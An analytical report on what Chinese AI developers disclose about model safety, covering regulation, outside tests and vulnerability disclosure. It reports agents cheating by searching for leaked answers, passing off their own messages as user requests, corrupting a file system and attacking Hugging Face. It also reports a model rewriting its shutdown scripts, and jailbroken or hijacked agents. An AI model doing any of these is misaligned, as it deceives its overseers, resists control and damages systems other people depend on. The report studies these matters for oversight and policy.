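DeepSeek has given the fullest account of agents damaging a company's own systems. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang et al., 2026) describes the platform that runs the company's sandboxes. Agents searched the platform's files and communication channels for leftover answers, and tried to pass off their own messages as user requests. They also looked beyond the sources the task allowed, including for code on the software-sharing site GitHub.

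DeepSeek then restricted access to the files and channels concerned. One agent tried to get round the new restrictions and corrupted a file system, which then had to shut down. The agent was apparently looking for answers, not trying to cause damage, but such attempts can still disable a system that other tasks depend on.

Huang and colleagues also report accidents in which the agent made no attempt to cheat:

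- An agent ran an ordinary but far too broad file search and crashed the core of the operating system.
- An agent in a hacking exercise ran its attack inside its own environment instead of on the target machine, and crashed that environment.
- An agent started a command that never stopped producing output and filled tens of gigabytes of storage.

DeepSeek says it responded by limiting the files and internal channels an agent can use, even when the agent has full administrative rights inside its sandbox. It also restricts each task to a list of permitted network destinations and monitors its systems more closely. Before an agent starts work, DeepSeek deletes data left over from building the environment, so that no reference answers remain. Huang and colleagues admit that these controls solve only part of the problem and are not a general defence against destructive behaviour.

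Huang and colleagues do not date the incidents, count them or tie them to a particular model. A single unit of the platform runs about three million sandboxes a day, so the failures they list could have happened in one morning or over several years. Their experiments measure the platform's speed and memory use, but not how well its access controls work. Foreign users therefore cannot tell from the account how likely the DeepSeek model they downloaded is to misbehave in the same ways.

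### Xiaomi's countermeasures

*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), by Xiaomi's LLM-Core team, acknowledges a tendency towards reward hacking in early experiments. It gives five examples, with extracts from the agent's reasoning, in which the agent looked online for a fix that the software's maintainers had already published. In one, the agent was working on a documentation fault, reasoned that later versions had probably fixed it, and went to find out which versions existed.

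Xiaomi turned cases like these into training examples in which the model recognises its faulty reasoning and returns to the task. It also removed leftover solutions from its test environments, blocked access to outside fixes and told agents not to look for them. It then set another agent, the "hack agent", to look for ways to cheat. This agent found many weaknesses that Xiaomi had not seen in training or covered in its clean-up. The team kept fixing the weaknesses and rerunning the agent until it could no longer find a way to cheat.

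During final training, Xiaomi gave no reward for runs in which its grading model confirmed that the agent had used a leaked or outside answer. Confirmed cases stayed below 2% of runs for both versions of MiMo-V2.6. Each training step used about 25,000 runs, so if Xiaomi calculated the share over all of them, a rate of 1% would mean about 250 confirmed cases per step. The reported share excludes any cheating that the grader missed.

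Xiaomi has released its training environments and a record of how training progressed. This lets other researchers look for shortcuts that the hack agent missed, which they cannot do from the description of DeepSeek's platform. SemiAnalysis's count of safety results did not include Xiaomi.

### Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax

In October, Colville reviewed six Chinese developers' 2026 technical papers for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute. Moonshot reported that Kimi K3 sometimes crashed its systems during early testing, because more capable agents "explore more aggressively". But Colville found that the company did not mention any tendency for the agent to look for answers outside the sandbox.

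Kimi K3 may still have the tendency despite that omission. When the American start-up Frontier Security tested the model in August 2026, the company mistakenly allowed access to selected websites from the sandbox. According to Colville, Kimi K3 went straight to GitHub. Moonshot's engineers may have blocked such access so well that the problem never arose in training, or they may have seen the problem and not reported it.

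According to Colville, Z.ai reported that its agents searched online for answers, including on GitHub, when the sandbox had an internet connection. Xiaomi's agents behaved in much the same way. The behaviour points to a badly configured sandbox as well as a badly behaved model.

MiniMax has disclosed the least about agents and sandboxes. Its blog posts on M2 and M3 discuss reward hacking in mathematical proofs and in training realistic chatbots, but Colville found nothing in them on whether agents tried to leave the sandbox. The subject is probably relevant to MiniMax too, since *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) tested two other MiniMax models, M2.7 and M3.1 Flash, along with seven from other developers, and found that nearly every model tried to recover answers that the test had withheld.

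Colville's review does not describe any countermeasures by Moonshot, Z.ai or MiniMax. DeepSeek and Xiaomi published theirs in enough detail for another developer to copy, so fear of helping agents cheat does not easily explain the difference. DeepSeek's paper also makes it harder to argue that Chinese law forbids companies to describe failures of their internal systems, although a company might still worry about disclosing a more serious failure.

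### Alibaba's comparison with its rivals

In *RecreationWorld* (September 2026), Alibaba Token Hub, the business group that contains the Qwen team, compared its own model with foreign and Chinese rivals. It gave ten models 250 tasks, split evenly across five computing platforms. In each task, the agent could use a finished application and had to write a working copy of it from scratch. Alibaba withheld the original code where the platform allowed, and an agent that found it could have avoided most of the work.

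OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored highest on the tasks, at 58.1% overall. The researchers also looked at cheating by models from Alibaba, OpenAI, Anthropic and Z.ai. Colville reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the most inclined to try to leave the sandbox for answers, and that Alibaba's Qwen3.8 also tried to.

Alibaba did not measure whether the attempts succeeded, so the result is only rough evidence of the models' inclination to try. A model that kept failing to find the code might have made more attempts than one that found it on the first try. GLM-5.3 may therefore be more persistent than its rivals without being any better at leaving a sandbox. The result also can't be compared with Xiaomi's 2%, which counts runs in which the grader confirmed that the agent had relied on an outside or leaked answer.

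Alibaba had a commercial interest in a result that made Z.ai look bad, but it also published evidence against its own model and released the tasks and test software so that others can repeat the comparison. The behaviour is also a problem for Alibaba's own training, because it used Qwen3.8-Max to produce 35,000 high-scoring runs and then trained two other models on them. If some of those scores came from shortcuts the researchers missed, the two models would have learned those shortcuts too.

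### No disclosed harm to outsiders

Colville found no Chinese paper in which a model broke through a properly configured sandbox or caused a security incident on somebody else's systems. No outside evaluator had produced evidence of such an event either. The agents in the papers used access that their sandboxes already allowed, or caused trouble on the developer's own machines. Alibaba's firewall incident involved an outside connection, but no reported harm to whoever was at the other end.

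Perhaps no such harm has occurred. A sandbox without network access can contain an agent that tries to cheat. Gui tested eight Chinese models and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in one, giving them 20 hard software tasks from which the answers had been carefully removed. The models tried to recover the answers but did not get out of the sandbox. Chinese companies may have contained their agents equally well, although several have admitted leaving network routes open. If they have avoided outside harm, it is because of their sandboxes and some luck rather than their models' restraint.

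An agent may also have harmed an outsider without the public being told. Companies choose what goes into a technical paper, and even a fairly frank account can leave out important details, as Moonshot's did by omitting its agent's search for outside answers. Companies have to report serious incidents only to the authorities, and Colville adds that information about emergencies of all kinds has become scarcer under Xi Jinping. A Chinese victim might therefore stay as quiet as the developer, though a foreign victim would have less reason to.

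A developer may also not know what its agents have done. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face on 11–13 July 2026, according to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on the incident. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, partly because OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. Alibaba's researchers also mistook their alerts for an ordinary security problem at first, even though the activity came from their own servers. A company attacked by a Chinese developer's agent might record the intrusion but never learn where it came from.

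The most useful evidence for telling these explanations apart would be complete logs of the traffic leaving a company's training servers, examined by someone independent of the company. Investigators could compare the times and network addresses in the logs with intrusions that other organisations had recorded. A match would show that harm had occurred, and no match in complete logs would make harm much less likely. More technical papers like those already published would not settle the question, and neither would tests of downloaded weights.

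Instead of handing over its logs, a company could offer weaker evidence by stating how many runs it had checked over a given period, how it had looked for contact with outside systems, and whether it had found any. None of the six developers in Colville's review has published such a statement. If a company did, and a victim's records later contradicted it, outsiders would at least know that the company had missed the incident or concealed it.

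## Safety information that goes to the Chinese government instead

A Chinese developer that publishes no safety results may still have given many to the government. Companies must submit safety information when they launch a generative AI service, suffer a serious cybersecurity incident, or learn of a flaw in their own software. These rules don't require companies to publish what they submit, and the rules on software flaws also limit what they may tell foreigners.

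### The assessment before a chatbot opens to the public

The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since 15 August 2023, cover companies that offer generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. Article 17 requires a security assessment if the service can influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes any general-purpose chatbot. Article 2 exempts research and development that does not serve the Chinese public. Posting weights on a foreign website therefore doesn't by itself require an assessment, but the large developers also run services in China.

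The company sends its file to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, which checks it and passes it to the national regulator. The company also has to register details of its algorithm within ten working days of launch, but the regulator expects to approve the security assessment before the service opens. The file normally contains:

- the assessment report
- the agreement that users accept
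- the rules for workers who label training data
- a list of blocked keywords
- the questions the company used to test the model.

*Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (2024), a technical document from China's cybersecurity standards committee, set pass marks for these tests. A national standard has covered the same subject since November 2025. Under the 2024 document, the company tests its model on at least 1,000 questions drawn from a bank of at least 2,000, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The company also asks at least 300 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. The model may refuse no more than 5% of a further sample of harmless questions, which prevents a company from passing with a model that refuses everything.

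A company that has been through this process has a pre-launch refusal rate for a particular service. If the company had published that figure and named the model, SemiAnalysis would have counted it as a model-specific result. The Interim Measures do not forbid companies from publishing it. The duty of confidentiality in Article 19 applies to the officials and institutions that carry out assessments and inspections, and it protects the company's business secrets as well as state secrets.

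Foreign readers would learn less from these files than they might expect from their size. The 2024 document lists 31 risks. Eight concern what it calls core socialist values, nine concern discrimination, and most of the rest concern unfair business practices and violations of people's rights. The document also tells companies to watch for models that deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological weapons, but it sets no pass mark for any of these, so a company could meet every numerical requirement without testing for dangerous capabilities.

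The regulator may be taking more interest in those dangers. In September 2026 it updated its AI safety framework, which now warns of models that resist shutdown, deceive their evaluators or escape from sandboxes, according to The Indian Express' *China’s Z.ai disables AI coding assistant features after security issue*. If officials turn these warnings into tests for the filing, companies will have to give the state loss-of-control results that they needn't disclose to anyone else.

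The regulator publishes lists of approved services, which give the name of each service, the company, its location, the filing number and the date. The lists contained 302 services by the end of 2024. Zhipu's chatbot was in the first group to open to the public under the rules, in August 2023. The lists show that a service passed, but not its scores or which version of the model the company tested.

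### Four hours to report an incident

The National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Management Measures took effect on 1 November 2025. They apply to network operators, a term broad enough to include any company that runs an online service in China. An operator has to report an incident if it reaches at least the second-lowest of four levels. The official grading guide has many criteria, including interruptions to critical infrastructure and the spread of illegal content. Two are easy to express in numbers, and meeting either is enough:

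| Level | People whose personal information leaked | Direct economic loss |
|---|---|---|
| Relatively major | 1 million or more | 5 million yuan or more |
| Major | 10 million or more | 20 million yuan or more |
| Particularly major | 100 million or more | 100 million yuan or more |

An ordinary company has four hours to report an incident to the provincial office of the internet regulator. If the incident is major or worse, that office must tell the national regulator within another hour. Operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to tell the police and the department that oversees their sector. The first report describes the affected system, the time and type of incident, the harm and the company's response. It should also give a preliminary cause and any clues about the attacker, though the company can add these later if it doesn't yet know them. Within 30 days of dealing with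 the incident, the company submits a fuller report on causes, responsibility and lessons.

These reports would be valuable to anyone studying AI accidents, but the thresholds were written for data leaks and outages. Nothing in DeepSeek's paper on its damaged systems suggests that personal information leaked or that the damage cost 5 million yuan, about $750,000. If an agent ruined a third of a training run that cost $2.6 million, as Xiaomi's did, the loss might cross the threshold, but only if officials counted wasted computing time as a direct loss. Safety researchers would also want to know if an agent tried to leave its sandbox and failed, but the company would probably not have to report the attempt because it caused no loss.

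It is also unclear how the measures would treat an agent that escaped from a Chinese developer and broke into a foreign company. They define an incident as an event that damages networks, systems or data and has a negative effect on the state, society or the economy. A developer whose own servers still worked could argue that it had suffered no incident. The foreign victim would not normally be a Chinese network operator, so it would have no duty to report either.

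As Colville notes, the measures do not require an operator to tell the public. The Personal Information Protection Law requires companies to notify people whose data have leaked, unless the company has effectively prevented harm. A leak of chat logs could therefore become public through notices to users, but the law would not require such notices if an AI agent damaged a training cluster without leaking personal data.

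Two recent cases became public because outsiders noticed them. In September 2026, Chinese developers wrote on social media that ZCode, Z.ai's coding assistant, had copied their entire code repositories to overseas Alibaba Cloud servers without consent. Z.ai apologised that Friday, saying that an indexing feature switched on by default was responsible and that it had deleted the data. Users replied that they could not check this because only Z.ai held the key to the encrypted files. The following Monday, Z.ai said it had disabled some features and published the assistant's source code. On the same day, a company called Chengming Technology withdrew its claim that the uploads included its database passwords and employees' personal information, citing "wrong evidence".

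The Indian Express calls this a rare public disclosure of a security breach by a Chinese AI laboratory. Z.ai disclosed it out of necessity, since users had already published the main facts. To support its account, Z.ai cited what it called an independent assessment by the security company NSFOCUS and a think tank affiliated with the industry ministry, and promised to release the full report. NSFOCUS was already one of Z.ai's partners in testing GLM-5.3, so its independence is open to question. Z.ai has not said publicly whether it reported the breach under the incident measures, and based on the facts known so far, it may not have had to.

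*顶级白帽跳槽智谱，用AI挖微软漏洞，微软还得说谢谢* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, describes the other case. The research group Swarmchasers found that agents running on Tencent Cloud had tried to get round the mapping service Amap's defences against automated access. The agents were seeking data on navigation entrances for Chengdu Zoo and other places. The group observed more than 2,600 attempts in ten days. Some of the agents used leaked access keys, and some reached test environments that were not open to the public. The article doesn't say who operated the agents or which model they used. An incident report might identify the operator, but one would be filed only if somebody judged the damage large enough.

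### Two days to report a software flaw

The Regulations on the Management of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products took effect on 1 September 2021. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, the Cyberspace Administration and the Ministry of Public Security issued them. They cover vulnerabilities, meaning flaws that an attacker could use, in both hardware and software.

The main reporting duty falls on the product's provider. Under Article 7, a provider that discovers or learns of a flaw in its product must report it to the industry ministry's vulnerability platform within two days. The report covers the product's name and affected versions, the flaw's technical features, the harm it could do and how far that harm could spread. If the flaw comes from another organisation's component, the provider must tell that organisation immediately. The two-day limit runs from the discovery,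 so the ministry will often receive the details before anyone has written a fix. It could use them to warn Chinese companies, but a state could also use an unfixed flaw in an attack.

Article 10 encourages, but does not require, people who find flaws in other organisations' products to report them to the ministry or to other state databases. Article 9 generally bars them from revealing a flaw before the provider has a fix. If they think early publication is necessary, they must consult the provider and report to the industry and public security ministries, which assess the case before publication. Article 9 also bars them from publishing tools made specifically for exploiting flaws.

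Until a vulnerability is public, Article 9 also bars anyone it covers from giving details of the flaw to any overseas organisation or individual except the provider of the affected product. If GLM-5.3 finds a flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system maintained by volunteers around the world, Z.ai may tell the FreeBSD project at once, but it may not give the details to an American coordination centre, a foreign AI company or a safety institute that wants to verify the model's abilities.

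This is the clearest case of a Chinese rule directly blocking a kind of AI safety evidence from going abroad. If a developer said its model had found two thousand unknown flaws, a foreign evaluator could best test that claim by examining a random sample. The developer could not lawfully provide that sample.

The ban does not cover ordinary benchmark scores. Z.ai, for example, claimed the top result on a test called CyberGym. Its 1,507 tasks are built from flaws that became public between January 2017 and April 2025, according to *GLM-5.3: new post-training and cyber benchmarks* (2026), by the technology firm noze. The model has to produce an input that triggers a known flaw, so publishing its score reveals no secret vulnerability.

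The rules can also apply to an AI company's own products. Z.ai called the ZCode problem a software vulnerability and said it had patched it. If that description is accurate, the rules required the company to inform the industry ministry within two days. In its Monday statement, Z.ai promised to set up an ongoing process for vulnerability reports, although Article 5 has since 2021 required providers to maintain a channel for receiving them.

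### Alibaba Cloud and Log4j

Within three months of the rules taking effect, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found one of the most serious software flaws in years. It was in Log4j, a free component that Java programs use to record their activity. An attacker could take over a server by getting it to record a specially written line of text. A huge number of companies used Log4j, often without knowing it, because it was built into other software.

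Alibaba Cloud reported the flaw on 24 November 2021 to the Apache Software Foundation, the American non-profit that maintains Log4j. The flaw became public around 9 December. The industry ministry said its platform first received a report on 9 December, from other cybersecurity organisations, 15 days after Alibaba Cloud had told Apache.

On 22 December the Chinese newspaper *21st Century Business Herald* reported that the ministry had suspended Alibaba Cloud for six months as a partner in its platform for sharing information on threats and vulnerabilities, and would then review whether to restore the partnership. The ministry reportedly faulted the company for not promptly informing the telecommunications authority (the ministry itself) and for not effectively supporting the ministry's work on threats and vulnerabilities.

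The ministry faulted Alibaba Cloud for not telling the Chinese government about the Log4j flaw, not for telling Apache. Apache provides Log4j, so the exception for a product's provider allowed Alibaba Cloud to send the report abroad. Foreign accounts that present the case as punishment for informing foreigners therefore misdescribe it.

It is harder to say whether the company broke the two-day rule. Alibaba Cloud did not make Log4j, and Article 7 covers flaws in a provider's own products. But if a cloud company builds a flawed component into its services, those services are flawed too, and Article 7 specifically deals with components from elsewhere. The ministry could also have relied on Alibaba Cloud's commitments as a partner, which might go beyond the regulations. Alibaba Cloud didn't publicly contest the decision. It said that its engineer had followed industry practice by emailing Apache,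 and that it had not recognised the flaw's severity early enough to share the information in time.

The penalty was light, since the ministry did not fine the company or stop it from selling anything. Other companies could still conclude that reporting a flaw to the state as well as to the product's maker takes little effort, while forgetting to tell the state can lead to a public reprimand.

### What Z.ai released with GLM-5.3

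GLM-5.3 made these rules much more relevant to AI developers, because a developer whose model finds flaws in bulk can end up with thousands of undisclosed ones. Z.ai published figures for the model's hacking ability when it launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, and The Standard reported them in *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*.

Z.ai reported CyberGym scores of 84.5% for GLM-5.3 and 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5. On ExploitBench, a test of exploitation, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. On ExploitGym, a timed exploitation test, GLM-5.3 completed 105 tasks in two hours, compared with 181 for Mythos 5 and 29 for GLM-5.2.

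Nobody had independently verified these scores at launch. Four days later, noze found no entry for GLM-5.3 on CyberGym's public leaderboard, although Z.ai had submitted three earlier models. Even an entry would have left some doubt, because CyberGym results depend heavily on how much the model is told about each flaw. In the benchmark's original paper, one model's success rate rose from 3.45% to 17.12% as it received more information.

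In its model card for GLM-5.3, Z.ai calls the model's hacking ability "emergent" and says it developed faster than the company expected. But Z.ai had been trying to improve that ability. Axios reports that the company trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments, and 爱范儿 reports that the company began systematic work on AI and cybersecurity in September 2025.

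All the security partners 爱范儿 names as testing the model are Chinese: Tsinghua and Nankai universities, and the security teams Cyber Kunlun, NSFOCUS, Qi An Xin, Tencent Xuanwu and DARKNAVY. Using Chinese partners avoided a legal problem, since a foreign tester who used the model on real software could easily have found undisclosed flaws. Z.ai may equally have chosen them because it already worked with them.

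Z.ai planned to reserve the most sensitive cyber functions for verified users under a "trusted access" programme. It also announced an "Open Source Shield" initiative to audit selected open-source projects and provide the model for defensive work. On 18 August the weights were not yet on Hugging Face or its Chinese counterpart, ModelScope. Z.ai released them after the two-week review, and the model card was on Hugging Face by 6 September.

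### The public ledger and its removal

Z.ai published a ledger of vulnerabilities on its own website as part of the launch. In a copy from 14 August, Z.ai's ledger counted 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects:

| | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Critical | 107 |
| High severity | 990 |
| Medium severity | 1,286 |
| Low severity | 53 |
| **Total** | **2,436** |
| Already public | 53 |
| Not yet public | 2,383 |

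The front page showed six recent entries, all marked as publicly disclosed, including flaws in the Linux kernel, Apple's Safari browser, FreeBSD and the website software Joomla. All six had a number from CVE, the international catalogue of vulnerabilities, and five also had one from CNNVD, a Chinese state database. The China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center, which foreign analysts generally regard as part of the Ministry of State Security, runs CNNVD. Some of the flaws on the ledger were therefore in a state database before Z.ai announced any change of policy.

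The total is uncertain because 爱范儿 says the flaws passed an initial screening and had duplicates removed, which falls short of confirmation by the software's maintainers. noze cites an experiment by CyberGym's developers in which human review of 759 crashes confirmed only nine new flaws. Z.ai's figure should hold up much better than a count of raw crashes because its findings were screened, but outsiders could check only the 53 public ones.

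GLM-5.3 also had a lot of help from specialists. The ledger named the teams that submitted the findings. By 18 August, Clouditera Security had submitted 1,364 (56%), a Tsinghua laboratory 325, a Nankai laboratory 212 and NSFOCUS 205. The ledger therefore recorded what specialists found with the model, and gave little evidence of what an unskilled user could find alone.

Colville reports that Z.ai claimed to list only vulnerabilities that were already public. If "list" means "count", that is wrong, because almost 98% of the flaws in the ledger's counter were not public. Z.ai may have meant that it revealed details only for the 53 public ones. That would fit the six entries on the front page, and noze describes the other 2,383 as under embargo, the usual practice while a maintainer prepares a fix. But the front page also linked to a list of all 2,436. If the embargoed entries on that list named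 the affected project and the type of flaw, they gave attackers a useful hint, and Z.ai's claim was wrong.

The difference matters because Article 9 limits foreign disclosure of undisclosed vulnerability "information", not only technical details, and any foreigner could read the website. A total of 2,383 would not help anyone find a vulnerability, so it would be hard to treat as a breach. An entry saying that a particular program had an unfixed, high-severity memory flaw would be much easier to treat as one.

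Z.ai later took the ledger down. According to Colville, writing in October 2026, Z.ai now says on the website that it will publish future findings through state vulnerability databases. He doesn't date the removal, but the ledger was still online on 18 August with the same totals as on launch day, so Z.ai removed it at some point in the following two months.

Colville attributes the change to the government but cites no order, official statement or account from inside Z.ai, so the government's role remains an inference. The inference is reasonable because the findings now go where Article 10 encourages companies to send them, and a private company rarely gives up good publicity without some pressure. Officials could have applied that pressure informally, leaving no public record.

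Z.ai also had reasons of its own to remove the page. Its lawyers may have decided that the embargoed entries were too risky, without hearing from any official. Article 10 requires anyone who sets up a platform for collecting vulnerabilities to register it with the industry ministry, and a site that combined findings from several outside teams might have needed registration. Software maintainers may have objected to a public count of unfixed flaws in their projects. Dated copies of the website from late August and September would help identify the reason, especially if they showed that Z.ai changed the embargoed entries before removing the whole ledger.

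Whatever Z.ai does with its website, a fixed flaw in Linux or Safari will normally get a CVE number and a public notice from the software's maintainers, so foreign users can still learn about it. But the change means they lose the running total, the breakdown by severity and the link between each flaw and GLM-5.3. A state database can list the same flaws without showing that an AI model helped to find them, and then nobody abroad can work out how fast the number of flaws found with the model's help is growing.

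Some of that information can still emerge through the companies whose products have the flaws. In October 2026 Microsoft credited a set of findings to "Yuki Chen using GLM from z.ai". Chen, whose real name is Chen Xuebin, is a former chief technology officer of Cyber Kunlun and has topped Microsoft's annual list of security researchers five times. He announced around the same time that he was joining Z.ai. According to 爱范儿, Microsoft gives credit only after a researcher has reported a flaw, Microsoft has confirmed it and the two have coordinated on a fix. He could lawfully report the flaws directly to Microsoft under the exception for a product's provider.

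Microsoft did not say how Chen and the model divided the work, so the credit is weak evidence of GLM's ability. It is also uncertain evidence about Z.ai's new policy, because Chen must have reported the flaws some time before Microsoft published them, possibly while the ledger was still online.

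## Tests of Chinese models by outsiders

According to a SemiAnalysis count in The Indian Express, leading Chinese developers have published safety results for only 3.6% of their models. They can do little to stop outsiders from testing the rest, because anyone can download most of the important models or use them through a public interface. Testers in China, the United States, Britain and Singapore have run such tests.

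### What weights and public interfaces reveal

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published tests of three DeepSeek models in September 2025. It ran the downloaded weights on its own machines, without the filters on DeepSeek's service, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study*. DeepSeek's V3.1 repeated misleading Chinese government claims in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2–3% for the American models. Because no outside filter was running, V3.1 must have learned to repeat these claims in training.

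A tester who uses a public interface sends requests to a model on the developer's servers and receives whatever output the developer's protections allow. Customers use the model under the same protections, so this test is more relevant to them. But the developer can change the model or its protections at any time, and a second tester may then be unable to repeat the result.

Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) compares DeepSeek's August 2026 model with and without guardrails. The model rewrote the scripts meant to shut it down in 40% of the relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them. Someone who runs the downloaded weights without adding protections should expect a rate closer to 40%.

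With either method, an outside tester cannot find out what data a model learned from, which versions the company's staff used before release, or whether the company's own tests gave worse results. Tests of downloaded weights also give no information about the safeguards on the hosted service. Foreigners know that DeepSeek's agents damaged its training platform only because DeepSeek wrote about it.

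Outsiders can witness an incident directly only if it happens on their own equipment. This may have happened in August 2026, when Moonshot's Kimi K3 got past a UK AI Security Institute testing sandbox, according to researchers cited in The Tribune's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Moonshot did not respond to a request for comment. But in October, Colville wrote that no outside evaluator had shown a Chinese model breaking out of a properly configured sandbox. Both accounts could be right if the British sandbox had a fault. Alternatively, the researchers may have meant Frontier Security's misconfigured test, which also took place in August.

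### CAICT's ratings without names

In July 2025 CAICT, a think tank under China's industry ministry that announced the country's domestic safety commitments, rated the safety of 15 open models that write code. Nine came from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. CAICT released the full results that November.

CAICT tested for malfunctions, such as faulty code, and for misuse, such as writing malware. AI Safety in China, Concordia AI's newsletter, gives figures for three kinds of task:

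- When a request in ordinary language asked for code, people without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts. In 9.5% of cases the output could do real harm without any changes. Against more advanced prompt attacks, the models refused less than 40% of the time.
- When a request asked for a malicious rewrite of existing code, the models resisted 53.7% of the time.
- When a request asked for an explanation of code, the models made errors, but CAICT saw less potential for misuse.

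CAICT rated one model as a controllable risk, three as low, nine as medium and two as high. It published most of the results without model names, so someone choosing between Qwen and GLM for a programming tool can't tell which two models CAICT considered high-risk. If "controllable" is the mildest rating, only four of the 15 models did better than medium, so CAICT must have rated at least five of Alibaba's nine as medium or high. The test included too few Zhipu or DeepSeek models to draw a similar conclusion about either company.

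CAICT sometimes names the models it tests. In a joint test with the financial technology company Ant Group, it found that 6% of the reasoning processes of DeepSeek's R1 involved sensitive categories of content. But when it reported a more alarming result, a tripling of harmful output under attack, it identified the model only as a Chinese reasoning model released in 2025. Researchers at Peking University did name R1 when they found that a harmless-looking phrase about mathematics could make it reason endlessly.

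CAICT's discretion may come from its dependence on the companies, which it works with an industry alliance to recruit. For its 2026 round, it invited them to register for tests in June and July, after which it would issue certificates and publicise results. Companies can advertise good results, and they need not register if they expect bad ones. CAICT's November report also left out biological, chemical and nuclear risks, although CAICT's president had earlier spoken publicly about their importance.

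### Concordia AI's risk index

Concordia AI names the models in its published results. Its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, launched in late 2025, uses benchmarks, red-teaming and data analysis to give models a risk index in each of four areas: cyber offence, biology, chemistry and loss of control. According to *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models had consistently low indices. Those models were among the most capable available, so the index evidently reflects safeguards as well as dangerous ability. The cyber index for DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models rose sharply at first and then fell.

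Over the year before the platform's first report, the highest index that any model had reached rose by 31% in cyber offence, 38% in biology, 17% in chemistry and 50% in loss of control. This maximum can never fall and reflects only the riskiest models, so the typical model may have become safer over that year. The maximum still matters for open models, because nobody can withdraw the riskiest one.

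In its report on the first quarter of 2026, released on 29 May, Concordia AI found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In its 12 August update, it found that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold.

Concordia AI launched a second version of the platform on 19 July, between those two reports. Part of the severalfold rise may therefore come from new tests or a new way of calculating the index, so it would be risky to treat the rise as a measure of how much more dangerous the models became. Foreign users can rely more on comparisons between models scored at the same time and in the same way.

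### American and British tests

CAISI compared DeepSeek's R1, an updated version called R1-0528, and V3.1 with four American models on 19 benchmarks. R1-0528, the most secure of the three, complied with 94% of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents based on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as those based on leading American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

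The jailbreak comparison may have been uneven. OpenAI and Anthropic don't release the weights of GPT-5 or Opus 4, so CAISI must have used a hosted service to test them, and the companies' protections may have been running there. If so, CAISI was partly comparing an unprotected model with protected ones. OpenAI's gpt-oss, which was also tested and has open weights, would be a fairer match. But the uneven comparison does reflect the choice between downloading DeepSeek and paying for Claude.

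CAISI is hardly neutral. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese frontier models, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, used the DeepSeek results to argue that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". But DeepSeek's weights are public, so anyone with enough computing power can check its scores on the public benchmarks.

CAISI's interests are clearer from what it measures. Its published findings on Kimi K2 Thinking, from late 2025, cover the model's abilities, censorship and popularity, but not its safeguards. CAISI found the model highly censored in Chinese and much less so in English. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that CAISI's 2026 evaluation put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier and compared its cost with that of GPT-5.4 mini. These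 findings are more useful to officials concerned about competition than to users concerned about harm.

CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute jointly tested Kimi K3's hacking ability in the summer of 2026. One test, ExploitBench, uses 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and measures how far a model gets towards taking full control of the target. The other simulates an attack of 32 steps on a corporate network of about 20 computers, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives these results:

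| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% |
| Flaws that led to full control | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average steps in the network attack | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. The evaluators had given it initial access and nobody was defending the network, so the institutes limited their conclusion to small, weakly defended systems. The evaluators had switched off the American models' external safeguards to measure those models' full ability. Kimi K3 helped with the attacks even though its safeguards were on. A criminal using public services might therefore get more help from Kimi K3 than from a more capable American model that refuses.

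Readers can also use the GLM-5.2 score as an independent baseline for judging Z.ai's own claims. In August Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, more than double what the institutes had measured for its predecessor. The test set-ups may have differed, so the model may not have improved by that much.

TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that the institutes called their assessment preliminary and that Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights later. Outsiders therefore tested the model while Moonshot could still have withheld the weights.

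The Decoder also uses the scores to speculate about how Moonshot trained Kimi K3. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of training the model on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on those outputs might be strong in general but weak at exploits, as Kimi K3 is. But Moonshot would get the same pattern if it had put less effort into the model's hacking ability, so outside tests can't settle the matter, though Moonshot's training records could.

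The British institute has also tested DeepSeek. It found the safeguards against cyber misuse very easy to get past, according to ASPI's *AI Under Heaven—01*.

### Models that notice the test

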